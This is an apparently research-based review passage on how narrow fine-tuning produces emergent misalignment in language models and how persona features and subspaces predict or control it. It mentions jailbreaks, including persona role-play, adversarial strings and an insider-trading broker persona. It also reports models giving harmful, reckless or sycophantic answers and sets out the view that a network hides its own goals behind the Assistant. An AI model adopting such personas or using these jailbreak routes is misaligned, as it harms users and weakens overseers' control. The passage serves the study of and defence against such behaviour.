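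## Predicting what fine-tuning changes from internal structure

If narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful by strengthening a character the model had already learned from text, something inside the network should correspond to that character, and removing it should remove the harm. Researchers have tested this in several models since 2025 and found structures that fit this description. Removing one of them throughout training prevented emergent misalignment entirely, but removing it only after training had a much smaller effect.

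### Persona features in GPT-4o

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o with versions of it that they had fine-tuned on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran the models on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and measured how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activation.
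2. They ranked the features by this rise and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

Feature 10, named for its rank in step 2, had the strongest effect. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a persona. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice and fictional characters' sarcastic lines.

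Step 3 selected features for their power to cause misalignment, so finding that they cause it is a weak test. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models was more informative, because it reduced misalignment in models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

The toxic persona feature was also useful for prediction. The rise in its activation during fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good data, the feature became clearly more active once 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, so testing the answers alone would have given no warning at lower percentages.

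However, a developer can read the feature only after some fine-tuning, so the feature can't replace a forecast made from the dataset. The same limit applies to a method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which compares the change in a model's weights with an "evil" direction in weight space. With a few exceptions, the similarity between the two identified the fine-tuning runs that cause emergent misalignment, without anyone having to sample a bad answer.

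Different features were also linked to different kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they had higher activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction. Two models with the same misalignment score can therefore behave differently, depending on which features raised it. The match between features and behaviour was only partial, though, and no fine-tuned model behaved just like GPT-4o steered with a single feature.

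Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis in four open-weight models and again found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with one feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their misalignment rates close to the original levels. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the character comes from pretraining text.

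Both studies began with a harmful behaviour that researchers already knew how to provoke. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but researchers would have had to know which behaviour to look for to pick them out by steering.

### A persona subspace found before training

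A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning might pick out something that matters only because of that training. Nadaf therefore looked for the structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

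Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, using 12 pairs of descriptions, and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each domain. Four directions define a subspace, a small slice of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. For two such subspaces with perpendicular directions u₁ to u₄ and v₁ to v₄, each of length 1,

overlap = (sum of (uᵢ·vⱼ)² over all 16 pairs) / 4

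The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Random subspaces would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the average for random subspaces. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way.

Most of what the persona subspaces share across domains is something other than style, because their shared core had an overlap of only 0.182 with the style core. Subspaces built from contrasts of style overlapped across domains even more than the persona subspaces did, at 0.801, probably because a casual register looks much the same in medicine and in code.

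### What the first training step forecasts

Nadaf also tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from its first step. For each of a set of questions unrelated to the training data, there was one misaligned continuation and one aligned continuation of similar length. The outcome to predict was the margin between them:

M = log p(misaligned continuation) − log p(aligned continuation)

With the optimiser Adam, the first training step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the training loss. The forecast adds up what those moves would do to M:

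forecast = sum over weights of (change in M per unit rise in the weight) × (+1 if the step raises it, −1 if it lowers it)

A network might have two weights, where raising the first increases M by 0.3 per unit and raising the second decreases M by 0.1 per unit. If the first step raises the first weight by one unit and lowers the second by one unit, the forecast change in M is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it lowers both by one unit, the forecast is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2.

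Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on Betley and colleagues' educational version of it. Across 75 groups of questions, the forecast correlated with the actual change in the margin at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps. Such a high correlation from one step looks like strong evidence that internal structure can predict what fine-tuning changes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation doesn't use the persona subspace and mostly identifies questions whose margins any training would move. The forecasts for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99. The forecast was higher for insecure code in 69% of the groups, as the persona account would predict, but the difference was only about 7% as large as what the two forecasts had in common. A first training step on harmless chat data pointed towards the misaligned continuations more strongly than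 a step on insecure code did, so a developer who used the forecast to choose between datasets might have rejected the chat data.

The models' answers didn't confirm the small difference either. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The contrast that defines emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was therefore absent or reversed in this model, so the forecast can't be said to predict it.

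### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf's stronger evidence comes from editing the subspace directly. Let U be a matrix whose columns are the persona directions at a given layer. Removing the subspace from the activations h means computing

h(new) = h − U(Uᵀh)

Here Uᵀh measures how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a vector to subtract. Nadaf applied this subtraction at three layers on every pass through the network while fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain. In other runs, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, removed it from a model after fine-tuning, or prevented the weight updates from writing along it.

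| Edit | Broad misalignment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no edit, 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Add it to the original model at the highest dose within the planned range | 45.4% | None with a random vector of the same size |
| Remove it from the fine-tuned model as it writes | Falls by 36% of its level | Rises by 1.6% of its level with random directions removed |
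| Remove it from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no edit |

The result in the top row held for all 83 groups of test questions. Adding the subspace at increasing doses raised the misalignment rate from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Nadaf had saved the subspace to disk before training any misaligned model, so the results could not have influenced the choice of directions, and in this case an internal description did predict the effect of an intervention.

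The subspace overlaps the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, but misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace at right angles to that axis. This suggests that the edit did more than make the model more like its default Assistant.

The random control for removal is less demanding than it seems, because four random directions contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, and removing them barely changes the activations. The persona directions may contain far more. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions, but Nadaf didn't run one. This objection doesn't apply to the injection, where the random vector was the same size as the real one.

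### What the edits failed to do

Preventing the weight updates from writing along the persona directions made no difference, which is surprising if fine-tuning works by strengthening those directions. One possible reason is that training can change something earlier in the model that the persona component depends on. Suppose a later layer sets the persona component to 2a, where a is some other quantity. Training can raise a without writing along the persona direction, and the unchanged later layer will then produce a larger persona component. The comparison with the runs that edited activations isn't exact, because Nadaf trained fewer kinds of weights in these runs.

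Editing the weights after training didn't work either. Nadaf tried to separate the harmful disposition from the ability to depict a bad author, but the edit damaged that ability more than it reduced the disposition. Subtracting the persona component from the change in weights also failed, probably because that component made up only 0.3% of the change. Nadaf then tried removing the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream and injecting the persona again. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the re-extracted persona structure lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to remove. These edits all used closely related methods to translate activation directions into weights, so a different method might work.

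Preventing misalignment also removed the narrow behaviour the model had been trained to produce. That behaviour fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five percentage points of its original level. If the narrow behaviour is reckless medical advice, it is arguably part of the same disposition as the misalignment, and both were measured with the same alignment ratings. But the edit may have removed much more than a harmful tendency, by leaving the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

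A milder intervention gives that worry some support. Nadaf restricted fine-tuning from changing weights along directions that several misaligned models shared. The margin for broad misalignment fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random restriction. The model's margin for depicting a bad author on request also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 under the random restriction.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a related possibility, that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart instead of selecting a worse character. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires differently for different assigned personas, as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful, the damage wouldn't be needed to explain the change. Similarly, asking Nadaf's edited model to play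 a range of good and bad characters would help show what the edit removed.

Nadaf also tested whether the same amount of bad data has more effect when it covers more subjects. It should if bad examples are evidence about the speaker, because carelessness about code alone has more innocent explanations than carelessness about everything. Training on four domains together raised the log probability of misaligned continuations by 12.6 more than adding up four separately trained adapters did. But the difference was −9.2 when Nadaf used the full margin, which also counts the aligned continuations. In written answers, the four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be chance. A mixture of only code and finance was misaligned more often than the four-domain model, at 41.0%. The prediction may be right, but this experiment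 gives developers little basis for relying on it.

All of these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and they don't show whether the structure came from pretraining or post-training. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during training also reduced misalignment at two other model sizes, but steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which can push the activation below zero, and training may then compensate. Removing the direction by projection only sets the activation to zero. The instruction "reduce the persona during training" is therefore too vague to have a predictable effect.

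### Reading a variable and controlling behaviour with it

The toxic persona feature gave an early warning of misalignment and also changed it when steered. Many variables do only one of these, since a probe can read information that later layers don't use. If w is the direction a probe uses and g holds the effect of each activation on some behaviour, then for small doses

effect of steering ≈ α (g·w)

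Suppose two activations always rise together when a model plays a reckless character. The probe may use only the first, so w = (1, 0), while the later layers use only the second, so g = (0, 1). The probe then detects the character perfectly, but steering along its direction does nothing because g·w = 0.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treated successful intervention as a test of whether an explanation is correct. They tried to make four models of up to 8 billion parameters write about ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, by editing sparse autoencoder features, probe directions and activations translated into words. Success varied by topic and model, and the edits often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt usually worked better. The models are old and the topics aren't traits, but the study showed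 that editing a feature with an interpretable label doesn't reliably control what a model writes.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia base models through eight stages of training. After 1,000 steps, a probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction, and in most of the other five it was harmful. This may be partly because Xun edited only one layer at a time. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer with a probe's direction disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering a range of layers reached the output. A failed edit at one layer therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the information.

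The effect of an edit on a trait also depends on the layer where it is made. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that personas were easiest to tell apart in the last third of the layers of three models. But in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, steering a 48-layer model induced misalignment only between layers 12 and 31, with the strongest effect near the middle. By the last layers, most of the output has probably been determined, so the persona is hard to change there even though it is easy to detect.

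*Function Vectors as a Model Diffing Tool*, an exploratory study from 2026, measured where traits could be detected in a chat model and which layers the model relied on for them. Probes for sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking were most accurate at layers 20 and 21. To test reliance, the study damaged parts of the network and compared the loss of each trait with the loss of accuracy on ordinary science questions. For sycophancy, the parts that mattered most were mainly between layers 12 and 18, roughly six layers earlier than the probes suggested. Agreeableness and risk-seeking did not fall by more than the science score at any layer, so the study couldn't identify which layers they depended on.

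Steering can nevertheless work where probes do well. *Steering at the Source* (2026) raised trait scores by steering a few attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Steering shows where an added signal can change a behaviour, which may not be where the model normally produces it. Damaging components shows where the behaviour is normally produced.

The largest published figure for the gap between reading and steering, a factor of about 26, needs care because it compares four edited layers with one. It comes from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In one model, steering towards joy at layer 27, where probes did best, raised a joy score by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times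 the effect at layer 27, with a margin of error that just included zero. In another of the models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading.

The choice of outcome measure can also give a false impression of control. The *Function Vectors* study took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and calculated the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. Adding this direction to the original model lowered its preference for safe answers on a multiple-choice test from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction lowered it only to 19.9. By that score, the harmful behaviour was fully installed. But when the original model wrote answers to 15 questions, the number of safe answers fell from 14 to 9 with the real direction and to 12 with the random one. Only two answers were unsafe with the real direction, and one with the random direction.

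Removing the direction from the bad model worked somewhat better, raising safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* likewise found that steering reproduced only part of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One direction may therefore contribute to a behaviour without being enough to produce it, and success in GPT-4o doesn't mean that the effects of every harmful fine-tune can be controlled through a single direction.

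### Whether a trait direction competes with the persona

A trait direction can be seen as the way the network implements a persona, or as a rival to the persona description where the two lead to different predictions. The toxic persona and sarcasm features are rivals to the single label "misaligned" because they separate illegal recommendations from factual errors.

In Nadaf's experiments, the subspace seems better understood as an implementation of the persona. Nadaf found it by describing a reckless speaker to the model, so the variable came from the persona description. The subspace then made the description more useful, because Nadaf could use it to change the persona without changing the prompt and to learn when in training that would work. No one could have predicted from the word "reckless" alone that editing activations would succeed and editing weight updates would fail.

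Implementation requires more than a representation, however. A representation claim is about what activations encode, such as a direction that distinguishes reckless speakers from careful ones, while a disposition claim is about what the model tends to do, such as give reckless advice across many subjects. The toxic persona feature is active when GPT-4o reads a villain's speech, but reading the speech doesn't make the model act like a villain.

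Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, observed a similar difference in Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation in which the model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious, and held its activations near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. This changed the readings during the model's turns but barely changed them during the user's turns, when they suggest the model uses the axis to represent the user. A reading on the axis can therefore be evidence about the user rather than the model's character, depending on whose turn it is.

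A disposition can also exist without a compact representation. In the *Function Vectors* study, switching off the twelve best units for sycophancy (nine attention heads and three blocks of neurons) lowered it only from 97% to 78%. The remaining sycophancy apparently depended on many components with weak effects. "Sycophantic" might still describe such a model's behaviour well, even though intervening on a few units could not control most of it.

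To support a disposition claim, researchers have to show that changing the representation changes behaviour in situations they didn't use to find that representation. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) tested this for the Big Five personality traits. It selected sparse autoencoder features by steering, checked whether they also responded to paraphrases, and then steered with them in a separate set of situations. This kind of test may not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computed directions for 53 traits and found that some resisted steering.

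Even a direction that passes such tests may stop working after fine-tuning. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait directions while models played different characters and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction depending on the character. The differences also affected steering and the accuracy of probes. If a developer monitors fine-tuning with a direction taken from the default Assistant, that direction may become less reliable just as training moves the model away from the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions useful across checkpoints and stages of post-training, but calls them "a representation-level summary rather than a complete account" of the mechanism.

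### Which entity a persona description is about

Someone who says that "the model" is reckless could mean the weights, one conversation or a character that appears in many conversations. Philosophers call this the individuation problem and usually raise it to ask which entity, if any, has a mind. It also matters for prediction, because a description that is true of only one conversation can't be relied on to predict behaviour in others.

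Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, re-identifiable profile of dispositions that makes sense as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They organise the evidence around three hypotheses. The first is that single directions act as gateways, turning on or off a wide range of behaviour that the weights already support. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, because training on code could hardly have taught a model new political opinions. The second is that a few directions form a persona space. In the models studied by Lu and colleagues, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among 275 roles, although this is a single study of three models. The third, which has the least support, is that the space contains separate regions to which models tend to return. Without such regions, characters would only shade gradually into one another,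 and there would be no clear point at which to switch to a different persona description.

They also separate personas from roles. A helpful assistant that plays Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. The prompt and style could look similar, so a description based on style would miss the difference. *The Assistant in Disguise* found a possible internal basis for it in a small Gemma model. Features that make the model behave like its default Assistant were active in 83% of ordinary answers on average, in 51% of role-play answers and in only 2% of stories. Assistant-like dispositions may often persist during role-play because many of these features stay active.

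Beckmann and Butlin take three answers to the individuation problem seriously. The individual could be the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the set of mechanisms that operate whenever a given persona is active in any conversation. The first is continuous, since later stages of a conversation can draw on everything computed earlier. The other two have more coherent values, so they are easier to predict. If a conversation starts with the Assistant and ends with a character that resists being monitored, one set of beliefs and desires won't fit all of it. Two persona descriptions will fit if we know when to switch between them, which the model's internal activity could show.

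### Testing a persona as a causal variable

Beckmann and Butlin also edited the model's stored record of the persona in the conversation about consciousness. A transformer stores keys and values, activations that later tokens use to retrieve information about earlier ones. The researchers moved the stored values for the model's own past turns towards the Assistant and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. On 12 other questions, about experience, AI morality and safety, the edit lowered the model's average score for the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Several kinds of answer changed together, as expected if a persona underlies them, but this was a preliminary test in one conversation.

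Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, came closer to an interchange intervention. They had Llama-3.1-8B play Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, and replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run as Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. The user asked why a sourdough starter had died. The similarity column shows how much closer the stored values in the replaced layers were to Priya's than to the nurse's.

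| Layers replaced | Similarity to Priya | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | 0 | Fluent, with no sign of Priya |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 15.5 | Priya, with fairly varied wording |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 10.5 | Partly Priya, very repetitive |
| All | 0.94 | 24.8 | Strongly Priya, repetitive |

Similarity was high everywhere, as expected where the researchers had just copied the values in, and it didn't predict the text. But the swap is too broad to identify a persona variable. The stored activations included information about what Priya had already written, so the model might have been continuing her answer. Swapping still moved the internal state towards Priya in a control where both characters processed the same words, so her words can't fully explain that shift. The outcome was also limited to stock phrases such as "um" and "I'm so sorry", which are evidence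 of a voice more than of a disposition.

Causal abstraction requires a more selective swap. In the high-level model, a persona variable P, with values such as careful and reckless, would combine with the question to determine the answer. Researchers would fix a subspace for P in advance, then run the language model as a careful speaker on a medical question and as a reckless speaker on another subject. They would replace only the part of the careful run's activations that lies inside the subspace with the corresponding part from the reckless run. The same kind of swap located the variables in the price task.

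If the subspace carries P and nothing else, the model should still answer the medical question, but as the reckless speaker would. The result shouldn't depend on which wording produced the reckless persona, and everything the persona is supposed to explain should change together. Nadaf's injections don't settle this, because they added chosen doses instead of copying the value from a reckless run. These invented results show what a partial failure would look like:

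| Behaviour | Careful speaker | Reckless speaker | Careful run with reckless value copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medical advice | 2% | 40% | 38% |
| Risky financial advice | 5% | 50% | 47% |
| Insecure code | 3% | 30% | 4% |

Here the subspace would carry a persona variable for advice but not for code. Someone who used it to predict the effects of fine-tuning would wrongly expect the model's code to become insecure when its advice changed. Averaging over the three behaviours would hide this error.

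For fine-tuning, the high-level model must also include the claim that the training data change behaviour by changing P. Researchers could test this by giving the fine-tuned model the original model's value of P, and vice versa. The *Function Vectors* study did something similar when it copied the outputs of 17 attention heads from an original model into the version trained on bad medical advice. Safe answers rose from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30. However, the study chose the heads for their effect on medical answers and judged written answers only to medical questions, so the heads may carry medical advice rather than a persona. It also didn't copy the heads' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original.

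Applied to fine-tuning, conditional irrelevance means that if P were the only route from the data to the behaviour, restoring P's original value in a fine-tuned model would restore the original behaviour, whatever else training had changed. Nadaf's removal of the subspace from a finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may arise through other routes, or the edit may have been too weak to block the route through the subspace. Copying in the original model's value at more layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

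## Behaviour that the persona does not predict

Removing the persona subspace from Nadaf's model left some of its misalignment in place. Ordinary assistants also do things that are hard to trace to any character, because nobody who fitted the character's description would do them. Marks and colleagues have a reply to such cases that is often reasonable but could be used to excuse almost any failed prediction.

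### Mistakes that no person would make

Marks and colleagues themselves collected several cases that the persona does not predict. In one, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed in its reasoning that it does, but its answer first called the equation incorrect, called it correct in the next line, apologised for the confusion and ended by confirming that it is true. People make mistakes in arithmetic, but they rarely change their minds twice about a sum they have just done correctly. Models with advanced mathematical ability have also stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry".

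Sometimes a model stops responding as the persona altogether. If a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, its output can degenerate into text that resembles its pretraining data. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote many lines of Python, apparently continuing a program of the kind in which that placeholder normally appears.

Meaningless strings can change behaviour too. Researchers with access to a model's weights can search automatically for text that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The strings they find look like scrambled words and punctuation, and it is hard to see why reading one would make any character more willing to comply.

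The persona account can explain some strange behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A human shopkeeper might well say that, so someone who thinks the Assistant draws on human characters has a reason to expect such slips. The answer about 3 + 5 can't be explained this way, because no human character makes sense of it.

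### A character badly rendered

Marks and colleagues reply that in most of these cases the model is simulating a sensible Assistant, but badly. They compare the model to a writer whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may want the character to be wrong, may believe the false figure, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would be evidence against the persona account, because the writer would not be trying to depict the character. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" looks more like the case where the writer believes the false figure.

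The model's reasoning contained the right result for 3 + 5, so ignorance can't explain its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model has learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This conflict might make the model's answers incoherent, just as inconsistent stage directions might make an actor's performance incoherent.

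They argue that the search behind the meaningless strings selects text that makes the answer open with agreement, such as "Sure". After that opening, a helpful continuation is the most consistent one, whoever is speaking. They liken this to getting a story's author drunk. They don't apply this explanation to the raw Python, where they accept that the model has stopped simulating the Assistant.

### When the reply protects the theory from refutation

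*R²A* (2026), a paper on adapting personas to tasks, offers a way to make the reply more precise. It separates the selection of a persona from its realisation, meaning how the model acts once it has selected one. With a finite set of characters, the formula is

P(behaviour | context) = sum over characters of P(character | context) × P(behaviour | character, context)

Suppose a model gets 30% of certain sums wrong. It might be playing a competent character 70% of the time and a character who always gets these sums wrong the other 30%. Or it might always be playing the competent character but getting 30% of that character's sums wrong. Either explanation could be adjusted to fit any other error rate. If someone can decide after seeing the behaviour how often the model plays each character and how accurately it does that character's sums, nothing could count against the theory.

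The reply becomes testable once other evidence fixes one of the factors. For example, researchers could have the model do the same sums in other voices. These error rates are invented:

| Who is writing | If the model can't do the sums | If the problem is specific to the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | 30% | 30% |
| A mathematics professor | 30% | 2% |
| The compiler of an answer key | 30% | 2% |

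The middle column would support the claim that the character is competent but the model isn't. The right-hand column would show that the model has the ability, so the Assistant's mistakes would need another explanation.

The suggested bias towards "no" passes a similar check because it implies further predictions. The model should make mistakes on true equations, but not on false ones such as 3 + 5 = 9 or on the question "What is 3 + 5?" But these predictions come from a pattern in questions and answers. Someone who knew only that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable would have predicted a correct answer. So even where the reply is right, a character description can't predict mistakes without a separate account of the model's limits.

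Mistakes that serve a purpose the Assistant isn't supposed to have would be stronger evidence against the persona account. If a model is just simulating the Assistant imperfectly, it should make errors whether or not they gain it anything. Miscounting only when the wrong count raised its score would be harder to explain this way. A defender of the account could respond that the Assistant is dishonest after all, but a dishonest character should also cheat elsewhere. If the model didn't, describing the Assistant as dishonest would also fail to predict its behaviour.

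Some behaviour is hard to explain by missing knowledge. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models differed from people in how they chose goals for themselves, even when the goals and actions had meaningless names. Telling the models to act as human participants made little difference. This contradicts the prediction that the instruction would produce human-like choices, though models may simply be poor at imitating how people explore. It doesn't refute the persona selection model, because the default Assistant isn't supposed to be a human participant.

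### Drift along the Assistant Axis

A description of the Assistant can also fail to predict behaviour because the model gradually stops acting as the Assistant. A low position on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis means the model's internal state is more like its state when playing another character.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three frontier models pose as users and talk to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. Only the therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved the models well away from the Assistant's usual range. In one conversation, a user described a growing belief that the model was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

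Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. These measurements don't fit the slow slide that the word "drift" suggests.

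They may be right, but the 10% is weak evidence for it. Messages within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so most changes between neighbouring answers are small, noisy and hard to predict, whichever view is right. The latest message also reflects the earlier ones. A better test would put the same final message after several different histories.

One case suggests that the state is reversible. In a jailbreak, Qwen played a broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position rose again. Once its position was back in the normal range, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had complied with the earlier ones every time.

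Position on the axis also helps predict harm. Lu and colleagues had models answer one harmless question in a role, then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis shows that the model has left its usual character, but a persona description is needed to identify the new one.

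An internal measure also allows an edit that a label doesn't. Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the position along the axis. If v is the axis direction, with length 1, then

h(new) = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a position of 7 stays the same, because the minimum is 0. A position of 2 gives −3, so the formula adds 3v and the position becomes 5. Capping at several middle and late layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the effect on new tests may be smaller. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

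### A coin that favours the Assistant

If the Assistant is only a character, its preferences should affect only its own lines. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. In one version, heads means calculating a probability involving dice and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

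The model was writing the user's words here, and nothing in the message makes the coin unfair. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides of the coin, Sonnet put substantially more probability on the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The score was the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, averaged over 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. A fair coin scores 0. Base models mostly scored close to 0, while the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.66, equivalent to an 83% chance of the harmless task. Larger models in a family generally scored higher, though the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 slightly favoured the harmful outcome.

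OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so Nguyen could see where the bias began. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias rose from about 0.10 in the base model to 0.40 when the model learned from pairs of better and worse chat answers. The Think version went through the same kinds of stages, but its pairs compared stronger and weaker reasoning, and the bias never appeared.

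The bias also changed with the Assistant's character. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer ordinary user requests with bad advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, training on bad advice about sport or finance cut the score from 0.62 to about 0.11. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two kinds of advice made the score negative (−0.14 and −0.17), meaning the model favoured the harmful task.

Nguyen considered whether the models had simply learned what users are like, but that should have biased the coin towards harm, because safety training contains many harmful requests. Nguyen also asked six models which task they would prefer to do. They always chose the harmless one, and the more strongly they rejected a harmful task, the more it tended to bias the coin (a correlation of 0.62).

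These results count both for and against persona-level prediction. The description "the Assistant prefers harmless tasks" correctly predicts the direction of an effect in a setting where nobody trained for it. But someone who believed the Assistant's traits apply only when the Assistant is speaking would have wrongly predicted a fair coin.

### An agent, a simulator or a router

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what, if anything, a model contains besides its characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network is an agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. Understanding the Assistant completely would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because the agent could stop playing the Assistant. On this view, the coin is biased because the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's.

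The main evidence against a strong version of this view comes from text outside any dialogue. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model might. An agent with goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them in such text. But post-trained models aren't neutral in all text of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a bare list of instructions for making a biological weapon.

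At the other extreme, the "operating system" view treats the network as a neutral simulator that does not itself favour the Assistant's plans. A strict version of this view predicts a fair coin, but Sonnet's is biased. A looser version allows the Assistant's traits to influence other characters, which would explain the bias.

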